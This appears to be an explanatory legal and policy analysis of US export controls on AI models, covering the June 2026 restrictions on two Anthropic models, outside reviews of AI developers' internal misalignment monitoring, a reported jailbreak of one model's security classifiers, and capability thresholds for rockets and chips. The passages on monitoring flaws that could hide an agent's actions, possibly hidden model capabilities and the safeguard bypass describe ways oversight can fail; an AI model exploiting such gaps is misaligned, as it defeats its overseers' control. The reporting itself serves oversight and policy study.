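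Outside reviewers sometimes see evidence that the public does not, and it can change their view. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer does not want. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

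Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Their conclusion therefore depends on how well anyone has measured those capabilities, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in its list of limitations, under the heading "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

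The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication. They assessed Anthropic's monitoring rather than its models' skill at writing exploits, so the review is only indirect evidence about classification. It does show that a careful reader of the public report could have formed too favourable a view.

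METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic about how much the company's models were speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. Two organisations with much of the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached a particular level of capability.

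The public could not check all of METR's reasoning either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". METR's agreement with Anthropic, however, allowed it to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

OpenAI gave reviewers less freedom in a pilot that summer. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the company's internal monitoring system for about three weeks. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The summary still described serious flaws, including one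 that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

A developer could give BIS its unpublished test results in confidence, but a classification request would not have to include them, because no entry on the control list depends on how often a coding assistant writes working exploits.

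### When developers cannot rule a capability out

Some developers have responded to this uncertainty by acting as if a capability were present. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic stated that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections. Its policy requires them if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below it.

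Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out". Anthropic had decided that the preceding model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. It prepared them anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

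The protections included automatic filters for a narrow range of weapons-related questions and answers, and more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the weights. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives the company more time to notice a theft. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

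OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the designation a precaution.

These decisions reverse the usual effect of an inconclusive test. An unlisted model is EAR99 under the export rules even if nobody has shown that it is harmless, whereas Anthropic's policy requires stricter protections when that proof is missing. An official would be mistaken to read either of Anthropic's decisions as a finding that the model had the dangerous ability.

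The precautions also placed a fairly small burden on both companies, which could keep selling their products while they added safeguards. Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing costs and acknowledged that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions. A licence requirement could stop some foreign sales, so a developer that readily adopts its own precautions might still oppose an export rule based on the same uncertainty.

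### How far better testing answers the problem

Defenders of testing can reply that it has been more useful than this suggests. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's hacking skill before offering the model to customers. During training, early signs of strong general ability worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use, which began on 24 February 2026. Tests over the following weeks revealed the model's skill with exploits, and by the announcement on 7 April Anthropic had decided to restrict access. Outside testers, including government organisations, also examined the model.

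The tests have also improved. The AI Security Institute began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then gave them short hacking exercises, and later built whole networks for them to attack. Two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete its beginner-level exercises.

Newer tests can also detect partial progress. ExploitBench divides the work of writing an exploit into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. It repeats the harder checks with the target's memory arranged in different ways, so a model can't pass by reusing an address that worked once. Opus 4.6 never gained full control on this benchmark, but it made some progress on the intermediate steps, where earlier Claude models had made none.

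Anthropic's tests are good evidence that developers can find important capabilities before release, but weaker evidence that they won't miss any. Anthropic was already looking for the skill it found, and it had a large budget and experts who could recognise what the model had done. A smaller company may have none of these advantages, and the drug researchers whose software could design poisons had not thought to look for that ability. Testers must also keep replacing their tests. The AI Security Institute expects that test networks without defences will soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models.

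At a 5% success rate, a few dozen well-designed attempts would probably have revealed Model M's ability to write exploits. If the developer made only one or two, the law would have misclassified the model more because of careless testing than because of any limit on what tests can find. At a rate of one in 10,000, a careful developer could easily miss the same ability, and a customer with enough computing power could still find it.

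## What happened when the United States put two AI models under export control in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department did not classify either model. Its letter named them but gave no Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and no technical measure that other developers could use to determine whether their own models were covered.

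### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government knew of the release beforehand, but accounts of its response differ. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said officials had tested and approved Fable 5. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that officials had not objected.

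On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' report on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios, a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail.

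The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

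On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing them and future models.

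Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations at first. It continued to coordinate wider access with the government even though it no longer needed a licence.

### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for potentially harmful security work. When they detect such work, they block it, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because its customers need help with security work.

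The company could therefore describe Fable 5 as a general assistant that would not help with dangerous hacking, and Mythos 5 as a tool for defending software, without misleading anyone. An official who classified them by disclosed function would see two items, one much more sensitive than the other, even though both had the same weights.

Which view is more useful depends on what someone has access to. Customers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers reach the model only through the classifiers, so the product description is a fair guide to what they can do as long as the classifiers work. Someone who stole the weights would have the model's full ability, whichever product the weights came from. The administration worried that Fable 5's customers might get that ability without stealing the weights.

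The two decisions to ease the controls make more sense as judgments about recipients and safeguards than about the underlying model. Lutnick first lifted the controls on the less protected product, but only for organisations the government had approved. Anthropic describes one technical change made before he lifted the controls on Fable 5, a new classifier trained to block the behavior in Amazon's report. The model's weights apparently stayed the same as it went from uncontrolled to controlled and back.

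In Model M's case, researchers discover an ability that the developer did not know about. Anthropic, however, had disclosed the hacking skills of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April, and limited access to Mythos 5 because of such skills. The June news was about the safeguards on a known ability. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how export law would treat an undiscovered capability, but it shows that an honest description of a product can leave out much of what its weights can do.

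### How serious was the bypass?

The Trump adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account in a post on X the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a remark from Politico in which a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

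Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

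In its later account, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had found vulnerabilities and, in one case, had also written code showing how to exploit one, a detail missing from its first statement. This matters because models often find flaws more easily than they exploit them. But when Anthropic tested eight other models on the same vulnerability, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them produced the same demonstration. Three that it names as less capable than Fable 5 (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) also found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found.

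These tests are fairly strong evidence that Amazon's report did not demonstrate any ability special to Mythos. A later evaluation suggests that a model can reproduce the result in Amazon's report and still be far from the best at writing exploits. In July the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the next major model from the same Chinese developer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 could not use any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run code of its choice, whereas the most capable closed models, tested without their usual safeguards, succeeded with about 20.

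The tests do not show how far someone could have extended the bypass. Officials may have reasoned that a small hole in the safeguards, found within days of release, made a larger one likely. They also had reason to worry about the underlying model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Sacks went further, writing in a post that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The public descriptions of the report do not support a claim that strong.

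Those descriptions come largely from one side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. Moussouris had read the report, but Anthropic had given it to her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Amazon said it does not discuss the details of such exchanges with governments.

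It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. Refusing to pull a product within 90 minutes, without being told what the threat was, is different from refusing to fix a known fault. The administration says it had been pressing the company for hours, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate without a record of the calls.

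The parties agreed on a fix, a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also began working with Amazon and other companies to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### What officials have not explained

Lutnick's letter gave no factual basis for the restrictions. The government did not publish the letter, but reporters obtained copies and made its contents public. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had judged them all by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to have the order lifted.

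At a House hearing on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order had been based on a phone call and attributed it to the government's assessment of how risky it would be for the model to spread. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

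That answer leaves CAISI's role before 12 June unclear. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that were supposedly weak enough to make the order necessary. But this is Anthropic's summary, and CAISI may have reached its view only after the order.

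Officials have also given only a rough idea of when they would restrict another model. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything "at Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. This standard is based on capability, but developers could apply it only if they knew how officials measured the Mythos level. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at the government's request.

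Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards. In an August letter, a group of senators was still asking the administration what standards it used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

The government's silence encouraged suspicion about its motives. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some observers therefore thought the government was singling out Anthropic. It adds that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat.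 The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against this theory, although Anthropic had received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request.

### Two legal grounds without a list entry

Lutnick relied on two powers, neither of which requires an entry on the control list. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It authorises the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

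The same section of the statute sets out an interagency process with public notice for identifying such technologies, and the House members asked whether the department had followed it. Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because an is-informed letter does not go through the licence application process. This explains why BIS could send a letter quickly, but it does not clearly answer the House members' question, which was about identifying a technology under the statute. The government might reply that an interim control is meant to act before a longer process is complete, but no court has considered that argument.

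Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Those countries include Russia and China but not France or Canada, where the order also applied. Like other end-use controls, the section can apply to an EAR99 item.

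Lawyers have found the breadth of the order hard to reconcile with this provision. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Lutnick cited a rule about particular countries to restrict foreign nationals everywhere, and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on that basis. The government could answer that a customer in a friendly country might pass its access on to someone in China, but the same is true of almost any online service, so this reasoning would justify worldwide licensing for a great many products.

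Lutnick also did not say what kind of item the models are. If they are "technology", they must be information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and he did not name one. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. An entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, was still in the regulations, but the administration had stopped enforcing it a year earlier.

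By naming the models, the government avoided having to prove what Anthropic had designed them to do, and Anthropic knew exactly which ones it had to restrict. BIS could name Model M in the same way the day after the researchers published their discovery, whatever its developer had intended. But a company can sell the same thing under a new name, which is the weakness Easterbrook described with the bicycles. A list of names also gives other developers no notice. Lutnick's letter would have placed no new duty on a rival whose model wrote exploits just as well, and even a rival with a much worse model could not be sure that it wouldn't receive a similar letter.

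Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS identifies the technical parameters that concern it, the bureau could publish an entry in the temporary series it once used for geospatial software. Developers would then have a common threshold to check their models against.

### Is access through an API an export?

Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers. When a user abroad sends Fable 5 a question, only the answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control, and each raises a different legal problem.

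| What BIS would control | Whom this would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who ask for controlled information | Lutnick named the models, and nobody knows what an answer will contain until a user asks |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had advised for years that similar services export nothing |

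The law is clearest about the weights. Giving a foreign employee the weights in California is probably a release of technology, and so a deemed export if the weights are controlled. But Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's first concession, on 26 June, addressed this by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5. This removed much of the part of the order with the strongest legal basis, while the more doubtful restriction on foreign customers of Fable 5 stayed in force for four more days.

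For customers, the dispute is mainly about what counts as a "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology, and that merely potential access does not release it, because nothing is revealed. A user of Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code, so Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a question and answer as a release of the model. BIS's three advisory opinions on remote computing support the same conclusion, and they were still on its website when the order ended.

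The government's best reply may be that API access amounts to handing over the technology if a foreign company can use it to copy much of what a model does. This kind of copying is called distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories extract abilities from its models this way.

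Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet object code is exempt from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one. The analogy is less helpful for users abroad, because sending them object code can still be an export, although these users receive none of the model's code. The distillation argument also seems to support limiting automated questions in the millions more than it supports banning every question.

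The government could have argued instead that particular answers, which Anthropic does release to its users, are controlled technology. But officials would then have had to identify the controlled items that those answers helped someone develop, and Lutnick didn't attempt this in his letter. A ban on all access would also block the great majority of answers, which have nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein thinks the government could defend such a ban only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute.

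Harvard Law Review also raises the exclusion for published software as a possible defence for Anthropic. The defence seems weak if the controlled item is the weights, which Anthropic never published. It is stronger against the theory that giving users access to the model counts as releasing it, because Anthropic had by then offered that access to the general public. Still, an Anthropic account does not give users a copy of the model that they can pass on, as publication normally would.

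Other federal powers are no better suited to AI models. Sanctions law may cover remote access more easily than export law does, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### The lawsuit and the bill

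A court nearly had to decide some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, a US company that built its litigation software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set aside the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company also argued that the models and their answers were protected informational materials.

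Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on the merits. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that companies building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules. The government can use the same legal theory again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary process for new models.

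Congress has considered a bill to settle the question of remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's access, through a network such as the internet, to items under US jurisdiction. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, but the bill's wording is not limited to chips.

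Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power. An unenacted bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, because legislators sometimes propose to confirm a power an agency already has. BIS's own position is better evidence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. In November it issued its rule on remote access to chips without that change.

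In mid-November the Remote Access Security Act had still not passed the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December members of Congress were discussing chip controls for the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on China's remote access to the most advanced chips. That ban would not cover access to models. If the Senate does not pass the Act before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

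The act would solve only part of the problem that the June order raised. It would let BIS require a licence for remote access to a controlled item, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular model is controlled. If Model M remained EAR99, most of its foreign customers could keep using it without a licence until BIS wrote an entry that described it or sent its developer a letter.

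## Has export law classified other goods by what they can do?

Export law already classifies some rockets by how far they could carry a load and some computer chips by how many calculations they could perform per second. BIS could likewise write an entry that covers Model M because of what it can do, whatever its developer intended. Engineers can work out a rocket's range or a chip's speed from its design, but nobody can work out a model's ability to write exploits that way. An entry for anything "capable of" writing exploits would cover Model M, but also a great deal of ordinary software.

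### Three standards for missile technology

The Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) is the control list shared by a group of governments that coordinate their exports of missiles and missile technology. The EU's list follows this edition, according to *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The Regime's annex defines three standards for linking an item to a use.

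| Wording | What it requires | The annex's example |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | "Unique properties that distinguish them for certain predetermined purposes" | Equipment for a missile, but only if it has no other function or use |
| "Designed or modified" | "Specified properties that make them fit for a particular application" | A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, even though it can also pump other corrosive fluids |
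| "Usable in" or "capable of" | Being "suitable for a particular purpose", even if nobody configured the item for it | Any military-specification memory circuit, because it could work in a guidance system |

Model M would fall outside "specially designed" in this sense because it also repairs code. It would probably fall outside "designed or modified" too, since its developer never specified an ability to write exploits, and under the annex software is modified only if someone changed it intentionally. "Capable of" would cover Model M because this standard doesn't depend on the developer's intent.

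The annex applies its broadest wording, "capable of", to complete rockets and drones, but the two software entries for those systems cover only software "specially designed or modified" for a stated task.

### Trading payload for range

Category I, the annex's most sensitive class, includes rockets that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. Range means the distance the rocket could fly with full tanks, on the trajectory that takes it farthest, in a standard atmosphere without wind. Governments must ignore "operational restrictions" and data-link limits when calculating it. A drone with enough fuel for 400 km therefore has a range of 400 km, even if its operator loses radio contact after 150 km.

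Suppose a manufacturer declares that its rocket carries 600 kg for 280 km. The declared range is below the threshold, but under the annex, governments are to take account of the ability to trade range for payload, so they need to know how far the rocket would fly with 500 kg.

A simplified calculation ignores air resistance, the pull of gravity while the engine burns and the curvature of the Earth. The range then grows with the square of the rocket's speed when its fuel runs out. That speed is proportional to the natural logarithm of the starting mass divided by the final mass. If the rocket holds 3,000 kg of fuel and weighs 800 kg without fuel or payload, its mass falls from 4,400 kg to 1,400 kg with the declared payload, and from 4,300 kg to 1,300 kg with the lighter one. The range with 500 kg is therefore:

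280 × [ln(4,300/1,300) ÷ ln(4,400/1,400)]² ≈ 306 km

The rocket belongs in Category I, although its manufacturer declared a range of only 280 km. A second rocket with the same declared figures, but with 4,000 kg of fuel and an empty weight of 1,200 kg, would carry a 500 kg payload only 299 km and so just miss Category I. It would pass 300 km with a slightly lighter payload, so it would fall under Item 19, a less sensitive entry for rockets that can fly that far only with payloads under 500 kg.

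Both manufacturers could have declared their figures honestly. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of an older handbook to the annex, warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ significantly from its maker's specifications or intended use.

According to the chapter, drones can be harder to assess than ballistic missiles. An engineer who knows the masses can still settle the question without a launch.

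If BIS ignored operational restrictions on AI models in the same way, it would disregard their safeguards and treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one item. A rocket's buyer gets the whole rocket, so the comparison is closer for someone who holds a model's weights than for a customer of a hosted model.

### How BIS measures a chip

In October 2022 the United States began to control the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models, under ECCN 3A090. The main measure is now "total processing performance" (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines in a reprint of the entry:

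TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

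ECCN 3A090.a covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the relevant silicon in square millimetres. Paragraph b covers a band of less powerful chips.

BIS uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which it assumes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature. The test therefore still depends on what the manufacturer discloses, but a company that sells chips for their speed has a commercial reason to advertise a high figure.

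### Designing around the threshold

The 2022 version of the test also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which had slower connections but kept most of the computing power. In the January 2025 rule that the reprint corrected, BIS said that some chips outside the original controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

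BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with simpler ones. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), performance density replaced connection speed. The rule also required companies to notify BIS before exporting certain chips in a "gray zone" below the main threshold.

A density threshold makes it harder to avoid the control by splitting a chip. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 mm², which gives a density of 6. If the maker splits it into two chips, each has a TPP of 2,400 but the same density, so 3A090.a covers both. Splitting it into four would lower each chip's TPP to 1,200, below the entry's minimum, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

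Companies can also hide a chip's performance. In the January 2025 rule, BIS gives the example of a customer who orders a chip with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, the level at which manufacturers had to be suspicious. Another company then packages the chip into a product that exceeds the performance threshold. The manufacturer may be unable to check, because its contract can forbid it from analysing the design and because performance is hard to judge from a design file.

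BIS therefore turned to "verifiable technical metrics", such as transistor count and manufacturing process. Manufacturers and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, for example with figures from a BIS-approved designer.

### Where the chip's purpose still matters

ECCN 3A090 classifies chips by both their performance and their intended market. A note excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. If two physically identical chips have a TPP of 4,000 and a performance density of 8, and one is sold for data centres and the other for video games, the entry covers only the first.

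At a performance score of 4,800 or above, the entry covers both chips whatever their purpose, although the gaming chip may qualify for a licence exception. The note therefore protects ordinary trade in gaming chips only below that level. BIS could combine tests of purpose and capability in the same way for AI models, by exempting general-purpose coding assistants below a stated level of skill at writing exploits.

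The November 2026 rule still classifies chips by both performance and purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a continuing presumption that certain chips both fall under 3A090.a and are for data centres. Neither that analysis nor Holland & Knight's lists revised performance thresholds among the rule's main changes.

The rule changed how companies can rebut the presumption. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence for advanced chips. BIS can therefore treat two identical chips differently depending on where their designers are based, because it trusts some designers' figures more than others'.

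### The PlayStation 2

A capability test can also cover a consumer product. In 2000 Japan imposed export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 games console, a Sony spokesman confirmed in the Los Angeles Times article *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Japanese newspapers reported that the console could process images quickly enough to be useful in missile guidance. Exporters needed a licence to ship military-capable goods worth more than $472, so two consoles at $376 each required one.

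The console is a less exact precedent than the chips, because the press reports mention a price limit but no performance threshold. The reasons for the controls may also have changed. Hong (2000) reports that the ministry first acted in March because of the console's encryption and added restrictions in April because its components might be adapted for weapons. By 18 April the ministry was moving to simplify the procedures.

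Sony had sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan by then. Its spokesman said competitors were catching up and the rules would eventually need review. Performance that is exceptional in one year may be ordinary a few years later, so regulators have to keep revising any fixed threshold.

### Which of these conditions does a model meet?

The rocket and chip tests work because physics or arithmetic fixes the maximum, and because different people can repeat the measurement. BIS already relies on repeatable measurement for some chip exports to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must certify that the chips undergo independent testing in the United States to verify their performance.

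Tests of Model M could be repeatable if every laboratory used the same weights, flaws, prompts, tools and computing budget. If the true success rate were 5%, a laboratory that made 1,000 independent attempts would measure a rate between about 3.6% and 6.4% roughly 95 times out of 100. Two laboratories could therefore agree fairly closely on Model M's performance under those conditions.

The maximum is the harder condition to meet. The missile annex can specify the trajectory that takes a rocket farthest because engineers know how to find it. Testers have no such method for finding the conditions under which Model M would produce the most exploits, so their 5% is a lower bound.

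TPP gives a chip a definite classification, but it measures only how much arithmetic the chip can do, not whether its buyer will use it to design weapons or recommend films. The A800 shows that even a precise measure can miss some of what regulators care about. BIS accepts these limits because it can check the arithmetic. A control-list entry for exploit-writing would cover the dangerous ability itself but would be harder to check.

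### How much software is "capable of" writing exploits?

If BIS replaced "specially designed" in ECCN 4D004 with "usable in" or "capable of", as the missile annex defines those terms, software would only have to be suitable for generating intrusion software to be covered. A narrower entry might cover only software that can write a working exploit when a user asks for one.

| Software | Suitable for producing exploits | Can write a working exploit on request |
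|---|---|---|
| Text editor | Yes, because people can write exploits in it | No |
| Compiler, which turns source code into a program that runs | Yes, because many exploits need one | No |
| Debugger | Yes, because it helps people see how a program fails | No |
| Coding model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts | Yes | Yes, but rarely |
| Model M | Yes | Yes, in 5% of attempts |

BIS could argue that a text editor does not "generate" anything, but the annex's definition would give the text editor's maker little protection. The narrower wording solves this problem and still covers Model M. However, it would also cover most strong coding models, even those like Claude Opus 4.6 that rarely succeed, because "capable" sets no minimum success rate. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would need the same licence as Model M.

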